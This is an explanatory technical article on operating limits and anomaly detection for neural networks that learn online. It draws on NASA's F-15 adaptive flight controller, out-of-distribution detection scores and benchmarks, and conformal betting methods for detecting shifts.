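# Safe operating limits and abnormal-state detection for neural networks that learn online

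## Why a network that keeps learning needs operating limits

A neural network is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called weights. Training changes the weights step by step until the function's outputs come close to what its designers want. Most networks stop changing before deployment. In *online learning*, the weights keep changing during use, based on the data that use produces.

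Engineers use limits and monitors to keep a system that learns online within acceptable conditions. The limits define its *operating envelope*, the range of conditions in which it may run. *Runtime monitors* check the system as it runs and raise an alarm or trigger a response, such as handing control to a simpler controller verified in advance.

Any machine may need operating limits and abnormal-state detection, but an online learner needs them more, because tests before release are weaker evidence of how it will behave. A network frozen at release is a fixed function, so its test results remain valid as long as its inputs are like those in the tests. An online learner is tested with one set of weights, but within seconds of use it may have another, which depends on data that nobody had at the time of the test.

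The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) draws this distinction between "learned" AI, which is static in operation, and "learning" AI, which keeps changing. The developer of a learned system may retrain it on data from service, but each new version must pass safety assurance before it flies. Nobody can qualify each version of a learning system, so the assurance has to cover the learning itself. The FAA warns that such a system may adapt in a way that degrades its performance, or learn something anomalous or inaccurate, and it treats the assurance of such systems as a research topic. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) reports that EASA, the FAA's European counterpart, will at first accept only systems trained offline on labelled examples.

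Mili, Jiang and colleagues (2004), in *Towards the verification and validation of online learning systems*, argued that traditional testing and proving cannot certify online adaptive systems because these systems violate the assumptions behind those methods. Freezing the network would solve this problem but defeat the purpose of using it, as the best-documented case shows.

### The F-15 Intelligent Flight Control System

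From the late 1990s, NASA's Dryden Flight Research Center developed a flight controller with a learning network and flew it on a heavily modified F-15 fighter. According to NASA's *Intelligent Flight Control System* (2002), the controller was meant to help a pilot keep control and land after a major failure or combat damage. A conventional flight controller relies on fixed assumptions about how the aircraft responds to its control surfaces, and damage can make those assumptions false. In *Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System*, Bomben, Smolka and colleagues attributed most past landings of badly damaged aircraft to great skill and luck, and hoped that an adaptive controller would reduce the need for both.

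Generation I, one of two designs, had a frozen network and an online learner side by side. Before flight, engineers trained the frozen network on wind-tunnel data to estimate the aircraft's stability and control derivatives, which measure how strongly the aircraft reacts to a change in its attitude or in a control surface. During flight, a separate algorithm estimated the same derivatives from the aircraft's measured motion. The online learner, a type of network called a Dynamic Cell Structure, tracked the differences between the two estimates and built a map of corrections that the control algorithm used.

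Generation II, which flew in 2006, dropped the explicit estimates. It worked on the error alone, whatever the cause:

1. A reference model turns the pilot's stick movement into the response that a healthy aircraft should give.
2. A simplified model of the aircraft, solved backwards, yields the surface positions that should produce this response.
3. A conventional feedback loop compares the wanted motion with the measured motion and corrects for ordinary discrepancies.
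4. Three small networks, one each for pitch, roll and yaw, add a further correction when the error is larger than the conventional loop can handle.

The networks were tiny by present standards. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes (2007), in *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project*, list seven weights for pitch, six for roll and ten for yaw. The pitch network received the acceleration commands for all three axes, the current and accumulated pitch errors, the angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air) and a constant. It multiplied each input by a weight and added up the results. Every 0.0125 seconds a learning rule could change the weights. In simplified notation,

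ΔW = −G (E·B + D) dt,

where W stands for the weights, E for the error signal, B for the inputs, G for the learning speed and dt for the time step. D is a damping term that restrains the growth of the weights. A weight moved only while the error exceeded a threshold, the edge of a "dead zone" that kept the networks from constantly adapting to small errors. The engineers flew moderately aggressive manoeuvres in a simulator and set the threshold at 120 percent of the errors they observed there.

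The main test was a frozen stabilator. The stabilators are the two movable horizontal tail surfaces, and they provide most of the aircraft's pitch and roll control. With one of them stuck, a pitch command produces half the expected pitching moment and a considerable roll besides. (Nobody broke a surface in flight. As NASA explained in a summary of Generation II, software held the surface at a chosen position.)

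Flight data from a damaged aircraft are abnormal, but the network needs them to adapt. *An Approach to V&V of Embedded Adaptive Systems*, by Liu, Yerramalla and colleagues, describes a simulator study of the Generation I network. They recorded 40 seconds of normal flight and enclosed the 800 data points using support vector data description, a method that fits a tight boundary around normal data. When they then removed half of the right aileron, a large portion of the new points fell outside the boundary. Yet only the unexpected roll after a pitch command can show the network that pitch commands now require a roll correction. A filter that discarded all abnormal data would therefore stop the network from learning from the kind of failure it was installed to handle. Liu and colleagues wanted to diagnose the abnormality before deciding whether to block the data or let them through.

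### Familiar, learnable and safe

It is easy to treat "normal", "manageable" and "safe" as one thing. For an online learner they are three regions with different edges.

*Familiar conditions* are those that resemble the *nominal data*, the data recorded under conditions that engineers accepted as normal. Which conditions count as familiar therefore depends on what happened to be recorded. An *out-of-distribution input* is an input unlike those the model was trained on.

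*Learnable conditions* are those the system can adapt to through further training while staying safe. The limit of these conditions depends on the network, the learning rule and the hardware. According to Bomben and colleagues, how much the F-15 system could recover depended on the severity of the failure and on how much control power the remaining surfaces had in reserve.

A *failure state* is one the system must never enter, such as a collision or the break-up of the airframe. The *safe set* contains the states from which some available control can still avoid every failure state. Physics and the strength of the actuators determine the boundary of this set. Engineers have to compute the boundary from a model of the system's motion because they cannot find it from any amount of normal data.

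Even a familiar condition can be unsafe for a network that keeps learning. A full-stick roll is an ordinary manoeuvre for a fighter and normally produces brief tracking errors. Bomben and colleagues found that these errors tended to drive the network's weights towards a high-gain system, which reacts too strongly to each error and can fall into sustained oscillation. A detector trained on normal flying would not have flagged the inputs, because the harm came from how the learning rule adjusted the weights in response to them.

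The frozen stabilator shows the reverse. The failure put the aircraft far from normal flight, but after a short initial disturbance the controller rebalanced it using the remaining surfaces. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes report that for small manoeuvres the response was then essentially the same whether the surface had stuck at its trim position (the setting for steady flight) or two or four degrees away from it. Two test pilots flew formation with the stabilator frozen. An alarm at the moment of failure would have correctly detected an unfamiliar state but wrongly signalled danger.

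It is harder to tell which changes a network can safely learn to handle, and a falling error is not enough evidence by itself. With the larger offsets, the remaining surfaces sat closer to the ends of their travel, so a full-stick roll was more likely to run them into the stops, where changing the weights cannot move them any further. Unusual combinations of surface positions can also put high local loads on the airframe. The learning rule reduces only the tracking error, which does not measure load, so the network could get better at following the pilot's commands while overstressing the tail. Bomben and colleagues thought an onboard model of the loads would be ideal, but judged the existing ones too complex and unreliable for the purpose.

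### What kind of change

*Distribution shift* is a change over time in the process that produces the data, and it has two main forms. In a *covariate shift*, the inputs change but the relation between input and correct output stays the same. For example, the user of an app that predicts driving times has always driven to work on weekday mornings and now starts to drive at night. Driving times at any given hour haven't changed, but the app receives inputs that were rare in its earlier data. A *concept shift* is a change in the relation itself. If the city closes a bridge and the same trip at the same hour now takes twice as long, the app's old prediction is wrong even though the input looks normal.

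A stuck stabilator is a concept shift, since the same stick movement now has a different result. A monitor that examines only the inputs can detect a covariate shift but may miss a concept shift until it can also compare predictions with outcomes. The F-15 could make that comparison many times a second because the aircraft responded almost immediately. Many other systems wait far longer for the correct answer, or never receive it.

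### Missed detections, false alarms and delay

A monitor can fail in three ways. A *missed detection* occurs when a harmful condition triggers no alarm. A *false alarm* is an alarm raised when no harmful condition exists. *Detection delay* is the time between the start of a harmful condition and the alarm, and a correct alarm that comes too late may be no more useful than no alarm.

All three appeared while NASA prepared its safety monitors. The engineers worried most about a "hardover", a faulty network command that throws a control surface rapidly to one side and holds it there. Their original monitor compared the state of the aircraft with fixed limits, such as an angle of attack between −4 and 12 degrees, and returned control to the conventional system when any value exceeded its limits. *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test* (Larson, Burken and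 colleagues, 2009) describes tests in which the engineers inserted hardovers. In pitch, the monitor tripped at 6 g, but the aircraft's momentum carried it on to about 10.5 g. In roll, the monitor never tripped because the sideways acceleration stayed below its limit, although the engineers considered the response unacceptable. They then added a monitor that restricts how far and how fast the network's command can drift, but it sometimes tripped too readily. In simulations of the most severe failures, it occasionally disengaged the network within a few time steps.

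A tighter threshold catches more faults and catches them earlier, but it also trips more often on harmless variation. If a monitor checked the F-15 network at each of its 80 updates per second and wrongly raised an alarm on one check in a thousand, it would raise 288 false alarms an hour. Requiring five alarms in a row would remove nearly all of them if the errors were independent, but in practice neighbouring measurements resemble each other, so the gain is smaller. This requirement also delays detection by at least four time steps and makes short faults easier to miss. If a single check catches a real fault nine times in ten, and errors are independent, the monitor will catch a fault that lasts only five steps 59 percent of the time.

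Detection errors do more harm than usual when a network learns online. A false alarm may switch off the network just when a damaged aircraft depends on it. After a missed detection, the network keeps training on bad data, and the effect can stay in the weights after the original disturbance has passed. A late detection has the same effect on a smaller scale, since the network can make twenty updates in a quarter of a second. NASA's drift monitor dealt with these problems by responding in two stages. It signalled the network to stop learning as soon as the command reached its boundary, and disengaged the network only if the command stayed there for 0.10 seconds in pitch or 0.25 seconds in roll and yaw.

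### Where monitors can sit

A monitor can measure at several points between the sensors and the motion of the machine. At the inputs, it can test whether incoming data resemble the nominal data before the network trains on them. This gives the earliest warning but the least information about danger, as the frozen stabilator showed. A monitor on the learning process checks whether the updates are settling down or diverging. Monitoring the weights is simpler still. The F-15 system capped their size, and engineers on the ground watched their values during flight.

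A monitor on the outputs can restrict the network's commands, as the drift monitor did, or attach a measure of confidence to each one. Liu, Cukic and colleagues (2006) tried such a measure together with monitors on the inputs and on the learning in *Monitoring techniques for an online neuro-adaptive controller*. They concluded that no single aspect of an adaptive system is likely to be a reliable indicator of correct operation. Finally, a monitor can check limits on the physical state, such as speed, attitude, acceleration and load. These limits are the most directly related to the harm, but the pitch hardover shows how late they can act.

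It also matters which computer runs the monitor. Bosworth's slides, *F-15 IFCS Intelligent Flight Control System*, show the network on a separate single-channel processor and the conventional control laws on a computer with four redundant channels. The safety limits also ran on the redundant computer, so a fault in the network's processor could not switch them off.

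## Describing normal data and scoring how far an input lies from it

An input monitor needs a description of the nominal data and a score for how far a new input lies from them. It raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Engineers usually have plenty of nominal data but few recordings of failures, and nobody can list every way an aircraft might fail, so the description has to come from the nominal data alone.

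### The smallest sphere around the data

Tax and Duin (2004), in *Support Vector Data Description*, built such a description by drawing a sphere around the data. Treat each recorded input as a point xᵢ with one coordinate for each measured quantity. The task is to find the centre a and the radius R of the smallest sphere that contains all n points. One faulty recording could inflate that sphere, so each point gets a slack ξᵢ ≥ 0, the amount by which its squared distance from the centre may exceed R². The method minimises

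R² + C Σ ξᵢ, subject to ‖xᵢ − a‖² ≤ R² + ξᵢ for every i.

C is the penalty for leaving a point outside the sphere, so with a higher C the sphere expands to include more of the distant points.

In practice a computer solves an equivalent problem with one multiplier αᵢ per point. The multipliers lie between 0 and C, add up to 1, and maximise

Σ αᵢ (xᵢ·xᵢ) − Σ Σ αᵢαⱼ (xᵢ·xⱼ).

The centre is then the weighted average a = Σ αᵢxᵢ. A point inside the sphere has a multiplier of 0, a point on the surface generally has one between 0 and C, and a point outside has exactly C. Only the points with positive multipliers, the *support vectors*, affect the boundary, so the monitor can discard the rest.

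Users often set C to 1/(nf), where f is the fraction of the data they expect to be outliers. Since every point outside the sphere has multiplier C and the multipliers add up to 1, at most nf points can be outside. For 800 points and f = 0.01, C is 0.125 and the limit is eight points. Chang, Lee and Lin showed in *A Revisit to Support Vector Data Description* that the slack has no effect and the sphere encloses every point if C exceeds 1, and that the sphere shrinks to the average of the data if C falls below 1/n. In the second case, the monitor rejects every input that is not identical to that average.

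Flight data rarely form a ball. Tax and Duin made the boundary flexible by replacing each product x·y with a *kernel*, a function that measures how similar two points are. The usual choice is the Gaussian kernel

K(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2s²),

which equals 1 for identical points and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The width s sets how quickly it falls. The method still fits a sphere, but in a space with many more dimensions, and in the original space the boundary can bend around the data or split into separate islands. A new input z passes the acceptance test if

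d²(z) = 1 − 2 Σ αᵢ K(xᵢ, z) + Σ Σ αᵢαⱼ K(xᵢ, xⱼ) ≤ R².

The last sum does not depend on z, so the monitor can store it and compute only one kernel value per support vector.

Suppose the nominal data are just two readings of the angle of attack, 2 and 4 degrees. By symmetry, each has a multiplier of ½. For s = 1, the kernel between the two readings is e⁻² = 0.135, which makes the stored sum about 0.57 and R² about 0.43. A reading of 3 degrees has a kernel value of e⁻⁰·⁵ = 0.607 with each of them, so its d² is 1 − 1.21 + 0.57, or about 0.35. The reading passes because this is less than R².

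| | Plain sphere | Gaussian, s = 1 | Gaussian, s = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold R² | 1 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| d² at 3 degrees | 0 (accept) | 0.35 (accept) | 1.23 (reject) |
| d² at 5 degrees | 4 (reject) | 0.95 (reject) | 1.36 (reject) |

With the narrower kernel, the monitor accepts almost nothing except the two recorded readings, so a healthy aircraft passing through 3 degrees would trigger an alarm. An engineer could raise the threshold to 1.23 to accept that reading, but the monitor would then also accept readings up to about 0.8 degrees outside the recorded range.

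Kakde, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2016), in *Peak Criterion for Kernel Bandwidth Selection for Support Vector Data Description*, tested different kernel widths s on 267 points arranged in a banana shape. At s = 0.1 every point was a support vector and the boundary wiggled around individual points. Between 0.4 and 1.1 the boundary followed the banana, and the number of support vectors fell from 86 to 30. Above 5 there were only three support vectors, and the boundary no longer followed the shape. Kakde and colleagues proposed choosing s where the second derivative of the maximised quantity first reaches zero, which requires no examples of failure. On simulated data from a chemical plant, their choice came within 5 percent of the best available F1 score, which combines missed detections and false alarms and has a maximum of 1. But that best score was only 0.24, and a sensible width does not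 help much if normal and faulty data overlap in the measured quantities.

### The F-15 simulator test

Liu and colleagues used a Gaussian kernel to draw a boundary around 800 points from 40 seconds of simulated F-15 flight. Each point combined four sensor readings, including Mach number, angle of attack and altitude, with three errors in the estimated stability and control derivatives. They simulated two failures, a half-missing right aileron and a left stabilator locked at +3 degrees, in separate runs of about ten seconds at 20 frames a second. Both failures began at frame 100.

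For each frame, the detector returned a novelty measure, a probability-like number based on the distance from the boundary. In both runs the measure reached its highest values after frame 100. The missing aileron produced larger values than the locked stabilator, and points further outside the boundary, as expected from the heavier damage. Liu and colleagues ran monitors of the network's stability on the same two failures, and these also spiked at frame 100.

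This shows that the detector can react to two abrupt failures, but it provides little evidence about false alarms. Liu and colleagues give no false-alarm rate, and the two runs contain about 200 frames before the failures. Even if the detector raised no alarms in those frames, the true rate could be as high as 1.5 percent per frame (the usual 95 percent upper limit when 200 independent trials produce no event). At 20 frames a second, that would be 18 false alarms a minute. Neighbouring frames resemble each other, so they are not independent, and the evidence is weaker than this calculation assumes.

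The nominal data were also narrow. Altitude and Mach number are among the coordinates, so a healthy aircraft flying higher or faster than it did in those 40 seconds could fall outside the boundary. Because the detector was tested on only two severe failures, it is unclear how small a fault it would catch, or whether it would notice one that grows slowly. A follow-up study, *Monitoring techniques for an online neuro-adaptive controller*, used how long the novelty lasted as well as how large it was to separate passing disturbances from failures.

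Fitting the boundary was also slow because the time grew with the cube of the number of points, n. In *Validating a neural network-based online adaptive system*, Liu (2005) reduced this growth to n^1.5 log n by splitting the data into parts and combining the results. Ignoring constant factors, that reduces the work for 800 points from about 500 million steps to about 200,000.

### What other scores measure

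The F-15 detector worked with seven numbers, but a camera image has millions, and two pictures of the same runway may differ in nearly every pixel. Most detectors for large networks therefore compute their scores from numbers that the network produces. The last hidden layer of a classifier turns each input into a list of numbers, called its *features*, and the final layer turns the features into one number per class, called the *logits*.

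One family of scores measures distance between features. The *Mahalanobis distance* compares an input's features h with the average features μ of each class and takes the smallest value of

(h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ),

where Σ (here a matrix, not a sum) records how much the features of the training data vary. A deviation of 2 counts as 1 in a direction where the standard deviation is 2, but as 16 where it is 0.5. A *nearest-neighbour score* uses the distance to the k-th closest training example instead. *MM++* (2026) lists several refinements of the Mahalanobis distance, such as *Mahalanobis++*, which first scales all feature lists to the same length, and *relative Mahalanobis*, which subtracts the distance from a single background distribution.

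Confidence scores are computed from the network's output. The softmax function converts logits into probabilities, and the simplest score is the largest probability. The *energy score* is the logarithm of the sum of the exponentiated logits. Two inputs with logits (5, 0, 0) and (10, 5, 5) have the same top probability, 0.987, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Their energy scores are 5.01 and 10.01, so a detector based on energy can tell them apart. Neither score can detect an unfamiliar input that produces large logits for a known class. According to *CORE* (2026), all scores computed from logits alone have this limitation.

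Reconstruction error requires a second network, an autoencoder, which compresses each input and rebuilds it. After training on nominal data, the autoencoder should rebuild similar inputs well and unfamiliar ones badly, so the difference between the input and the rebuilt version serves as the score. But training doesn't ensure that it rebuilds unfamiliar inputs badly, and a simple unfamiliar image may be easy to rebuild.

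Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019), in *Outside the Box*, ran the training data through a classifier and recorded the smallest and largest value of every neuron in the monitored layers. These ranges define an *activation box*. During use, an input that pushes any of these neurons outside its range triggers a warning. If one neuron ranged from 0 to 4 and another from 1 to 3, activations of (5, 2) lie outside the box. The check is fast, but a single box can include large regions that contain no training data. For example, the box accepts high values of both neurons at once even if no training example produced that combination. Using several small boxes leaves less empty space. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) groups training examples by which neurons are active, clusters similar groups, and fits one box to each cluster.

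### How well the scores detect unfamiliar inputs

Researchers usually compare detectors with two numbers. The *miss rate* (FPR@95 in the literature) is the share of unfamiliar inputs that a detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95 percent of familiar ones. *AUROC* is the probability that a random unfamiliar input gets a more abnormal score than a random familiar one, so random scoring gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

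Detector rankings depend heavily on the network. *MahaVar* (2026) tested detectors on classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and averaged the results over five collections of unfamiliar images. Among four of the detectors, SCALE, an energy score that first rescales the network's activations, had the lowest miss rate on ResNet-50, a convolutional network, and the highest on Swin-B, a transformer. Another detector, ViM, combines features with logits.

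| Score | Miss rate, ResNet-50 | Miss rate, Swin-B |
|---|---|---|
| SCALE | 38% | 88% |
| ViM | 58% | 56% |
| Nearest neighbour | 61% | 60% |
| Energy | 64% | 76% |

*CORE* reports nearly the opposite pattern. In its benchmarks, logit scores were the most consistent across architectures, and feature scores differed most between convolutional networks and transformers. The two works used different networks and variants of the scores, which may explain the conflict. Either way, an engineer has to test a detector on the network it will monitor rather than pick one from a published ranking.

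Larger networks have not solved the problem. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026), a benchmark built from images in ImageNet's validation set, tested 21 detectors on supervised models. The best combination, a seven-billion-parameter model with a Mahalanobis score, still had a miss rate of 64.4 percent, compared with 80.2 percent for the best detector on ResNet-50.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that no refinement of these scores can fix such failures, because nothing in training makes a classifier learn features beyond those that separate its own classes. They trained a small network on pictures of airplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The features of dogs overlapped with those of cats, and the Mahalanobis distance achieved an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance. Confidence scores instead measure uncertainty about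 which known class to choose. A photograph with two labelled objects causes this uncertainty even though it is familiar. When Li and colleagues compared such photographs with unfamiliar ones, the AUROC was only about 0.6.

A linear classifier trained on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images gave an estimate of the best result any feature score could achieve. Even with access to unfamiliar images during training, and with the largest model tested, its error on a hard collection of images stayed above 5 percent. Most practical detectors did far worse because they weighted irrelevant features too heavily. Keeping only the most useful directions in feature space improved detection with the Mahalanobis distance by more than ten points on average, but the useful directions differed from one kind of unfamiliar input to another. Tuning a detector on past anomalies may therefore make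 it worse at finding new kinds.

Modelling the probability of the inputs directly doesn't necessarily improve detection. Li and colleagues fitted a mixture of Gaussians to ImageNet features, and detection improved steadily as they deliberately made the fit worse. An input can be improbable under the nominal distribution without being more probable under any other, and a model can't compare the two without knowing the alternative. Li and colleagues also tried using the error of a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from images, as a score, and it failed badly.

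### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong outputs

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that even a detector that identified every unfamiliar input would be a poor safety monitor, because a monitor should detect when the network's output is wrong. They call the set of inputs on which a network is correct its *model scope*. A network can be correct on unfamiliar inputs and wrong on familiar ones, so the detector can reject correct outputs and miss errors. In one of their examples, brightening test images by a factor of two lowered a classifier's accuracy from 94 to 80 percent. A monitor that rejected all the brightened images would discard four correct answers for every error it caught.

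They tested the objection with 27 sets of unfamiliar images and two network designs. They knew which images were unfamiliar, so they could simulate a detector that flagged exactly those images and count how many of the classifier's errors it caught. When the unfamiliar images belonged to new classes, which the classifier always gets wrong, the perfect detector missed more than 7 percent of all errors in most cases, because the classifier also made mistakes on familiar images. It missed more when the unfamiliar images were altered versions of familiar ones.

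These figures may overstate how useful a perfect detector would be, because each test combined an ordinary test set with a whole collection of unfamiliar images. Unfamiliar inputs may be rare in use. For example, a network might receive 990 familiar inputs and ten unfamiliar ones, and be wrong on 5 percent of the familiar inputs and all of the unfamiliar ones. It would make about 60 errors, and a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would catch ten of them.

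An experiment with landing aircraft shows the difference in a practical system. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, trained a network to find the runway in a camera image and added three monitors:

- An operating-envelope monitor checked whether the aircraft's position and attitude lay within fixed limits for a landing approach.
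- An image-property monitor measured brightness, saturation, entropy and the amount of edges, and rejected images with values in the extreme tails of the training data.
- An activation-box monitor checked the logits against boxes fitted to the network's correct detections.

The network was wrong on 20.2 percent of 2,212 ordinary test images, counting any missed runway, false detection or poorly placed outline as an error. The last column of the table follows from the rates Dario and colleagues report.

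| Monitor | Images rejected | Errors caught, as share of all images | Share of rejected images that were errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating envelope | 20.5% | 4.6% | 22% |
| Image properties | 19.1% | 4.1% | 21% |
| Activation boxes | 10.6% | 4.0% | 38% |
| All three | 40.8% | 9.7% | 24% |

If a monitor rejected images at random, about 20 percent of the rejected images would be errors. The operating-envelope and image-property monitors did hardly better than that. Together, the three monitors catch about half of the errors, and their gains nearly add up. Dario and colleagues take this as a sign that the monitors complement each other, but the gains from independent monitors that reject at random would nearly add up too. On these images, only the boxes gave clear evidence of predicting errors.

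The result changed when Dario and colleagues corrupted the images. Under the heaviest noise, the network was wrong on 81.6 percent of images. The image-property monitor rejected every image, while the boxes caught errors on only 4.7 percent of images. The boxes depend on the network's own logits, which corruption disturbs. The image-property monitor also missed many errors under medium frosted blur, where the network was wrong on 38.6 percent of images and the monitor caught errors on only 6.0 percent. Its perfect detection under heavy noise is less impressive because it also rejected almost every image under light noise, when the network was still right on two thirds of them.

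The objection is correct about error prediction, and training a monitor with errors in mind helps somewhat. Guérin and colleagues found that fitting activation boxes only to examples the network had classified correctly, instead of to all training data, raised the share of errors caught from 75 to 77 percent on average, with almost no loss of precision. Predicting errors may also conflict with detecting unfamiliar inputs. *VOLTA* (2026) describes earlier findings that many scores that improve the detection of unfamiliar inputs become worse at separating right from wrong answers on familiar ones.

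Unfamiliarity is still worth measuring because a monitor can score an input before the correct answer is available, and it may have to act within a fraction of a second, as with a frozen stabilator. A network may be right on an unfamiliar input, but the tests before release give no evidence that it will be. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) separates the conditions in which a system needs assurance from the part of them that its model covers, and notes that errors also occur within the covered part. A detector can flag inputs that fall outside that part, but engineers need other checks for errors within it.

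Online learning adds a further reason, because the monitor has to judge whether the network should train on an input and can't do so from the current output alone. A network can answer correctly on a faulty sensor reading and still adapt to the fault. It may also need to train on data for which its current output is wrong, as the network in the damaged F-15 did. Unfamiliarity or error alone is not enough to decide what the network should learn, and a single input rarely provides enough evidence.

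### When the network behind the score keeps learning

All the benchmarks above use frozen networks. A score computed from a network's features or logits depends on both the input and the weights, and the stored averages, boxes and thresholds describe the outputs of one set of weights. When training changes the weights, the same input gets a different score.

A network with a single feature, h = w·x, shows the effect. Suppose nominal inputs range from 1 to 2 and w is 1, so the activation box also runs from 1 to 2. Online learning then raises w to 1.5. A nominal input of 1.8 now gives a feature of 2.7, which is outside the box, so the monitor raises a false alarm. An abnormal input of 0.8, which the monitor used to reject, now gives 1.2 and passes. Confidence scores can drift too. If training doubles all logits, an input with logits (2, 0) moves to (4, 0), and its top probability rises from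 0.88 to 0.98. A monitor with a threshold of 0.9 would reject this input before the update and accept it afterward, although the network still ranks the classes in the same order.

Differences between trained networks suggest that such changes can be large. *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (2025) compares two versions of the image classifier BEiT v2, fine-tuned on different sets of ImageNet data. Their accuracy was almost the same, at 85.5 and 85.1 percent. But with the largest logit as the score, one version missed 63.9 percent of a collection of unfamiliar images and the other missed 28.7 percent. The comparison shows that stable accuracy doesn't guarantee a stable detector. It doesn't show how quickly a score drifts, because these are two separately trained networks rather than one network before and after an hour of use. Guérin and colleagues make the same point in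 terms of the model's errors. New weights mean a new model scope, so the ideal monitor changes too.

Bayesian methods and ensembles of networks have an additional problem when a network learns online, because its data accumulate for as long as it runs. These methods flag inputs on which plausible sets of weights disagree. Li and colleagues found that this disagreement fades as familiar data accumulate, because fewer sets of weights remain plausible. In their experiment, detection worsened with more data until it approached that of a single network.

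A detector that uses raw measurements does not depend directly on the changing weights. The F-15 detector was close to this case because the derivative errors among its seven coordinates came from the frozen network and the in-flight estimates, not from the online learner. The learner could still affect these errors indirectly, since its corrections changed how the aircraft flew and therefore what the sensors recorded. When scores are based on the learner's own features, engineers can recompute the averages, boxes and thresholds after an update, provided the data they use are still normal.

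## Telling passing disturbances, learnable changes and harmful changes apart

A single unfamiliar reading may be the first sign of a broken control surface, which an online learner should adapt to, or the result of a passing gust, which it should ignore. Monitors have to combine evidence over time to tell the two apart.

### Duration and degree

*Monitoring techniques for an online neuro-adaptive controller* describes a monitor for the learning network on the F-15 that separated *transients*, disturbances that pass by themselves, from failures by how novel the inputs looked and for how long. The monitor filtered data before it reached the network, keeping transients out of the training data and letting lasting failures through.

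Suppose a rule of this type adds up a novelty score between 0 and 1 over consecutive frames and flags a real failure once the sum reaches 3. It flags a severe failure that scores 0.9 in every frame after four frames, and a milder one that scores 0.3 after ten. It doesn't flag a sensor glitch that scores 1 for two frames, because the sum reaches only 2.

A filter that doesn't wait lets the network train on every gust, but with one that waits, the network can't start to adapt until the filter lets the data through. In the simulator, Liu and colleagues found that the network needed about 50 frames, or 2.5 seconds, to adapt to a stuck stabilator, and longer to adapt to the half-missing aileron. Confidence in its output was drastically lower during this period. Waiting ten frames before letting the data through would add half a second to it.

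Extreme changes need a fast response, but it may take time to see that a disturbance is passing, and the full effect of a failure may emerge only after the network has trained on it. *Monitoring techniques for an online neuro-adaptive controller* doesn't remove this conflict, but it proposes monitoring on several time scales, with immediate checks on the learning and slower failure indicators computed from a buffer of recent data.

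With a rule based on duration and degree, an engineer who sets the threshold at 3 doesn't know how often it will cause a false alarm. The rule can also classify a lasting change as harmful when it is harmless, such as a climb above the altitudes in the nominal data.

### A running bet that something has changed

A statistical method solves the first problem by adding up evidence. It begins with a *nonconformity score*, which measures how strange an example is for the model. A common choice is the size of the error, |y − μ(x)|, where μ(x) is the model's prediction and y is the correct answer. If an app predicts a drive of 30 minutes and the drive takes 37, the score is 7.

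The next step compares this score with the scores of n calibration examples, which come from normal conditions and from outside the model's training data. If no two scores are equal, the *conformal p-value* is

p = (number of calibration scores above the new score + u) / (n + 1),

where u is a random number between 0 and 1. With 99 calibration drives, four of which had errors above 7 minutes, p lies between 0.04 and 0.05. If the data are *exchangeable*, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable, p is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. A long run of small p-values is therefore evidence that the errors have grown.

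To add up this evidence, imagine a bettor who starts with one unit of money and bets on each p-value before seeing it. A *betting function* gives the factor by which each p-value multiplies the bettor's wealth. It is never negative, and its average over all values from 0 to 1 is exactly 1, so the bet is fair if nothing has changed. Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, use the function

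1 + ε(p − 0.5),

where ε is −1 to bet on small p-values, 1 to bet on large ones and 0 to sit out. With ε = −1, a p-value of 0.05 multiplies the wealth by 1.45 and a p-value of 0.95 multiplies it by 0.55. Three p-values of 0.05 in a row turn one unit into about 3. Twelve turn it into 86, and thirteen into 125.

The bettor's wealth is a *test martingale*, a quantity that never becomes negative and whose expected next value equals its present value as long as nothing has changed. The monitor raises an alarm when the wealth reaches a threshold c. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) proves that for exchangeable data the probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most 1/c. To see why, suppose c is 100 and the bettor stops on reaching it. Because the bets are fair, the average final wealth can't exceed the starting wealth of 1. If more than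 one run in a hundred reached 100, those runs alone would lift the average above 1.

If its assumptions hold, a test martingale with a threshold of 100 has at most a 1 percent chance of ever raising a false alarm, whereas a monitor with a fixed error rate per check keeps accumulating false alarms for as long as it runs.

The method takes less account of the size of an error than the F-15 rule does. The p-value depends only on rank, so if every calibration drive had an error below an hour, errors of two hours and ten hours would count the same. Each p-value can multiply the wealth by at most 1.5, so with this bet the wealth needs at least twelve observations to reach 100, however severe the failure. An instant response to extreme readings requires separate limits.

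### Changes that come late

A bettor who always bets on small p-values typically loses about 4.4 percent per observation while conditions are normal, so one unit shrinks to about 0.01 after 100 normal observations. The bettor then needs 25 p-values of 0.05 to reach 100, instead of the 13 needed when starting from one unit. Prinster and colleagues limit the loss by dividing the wealth among five strategies. One of them spreads its money evenly over the three bets, so its gains and losses cancel and the total can never fall below 0.2.

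Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026), in *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times*, measured how a long normal period affects a related test. They shifted the average score by one standard deviation. The median detection delay was 24 observations when the shift came at the start and 216 when it came after 4,000 normal observations.

The method divides the starting money among many bettors, one for each possible starting time. Each bettor keeps its share in cash until its starting time, so the one that starts just after the shift has lost nothing. In simulations with the latest shifts, this made detection 2.0 to 4.2 times faster. In a test on ImageNet photographs, where 8,000 clean images came before the corrupted ones, the median detection delay fell from 245 images to 51.

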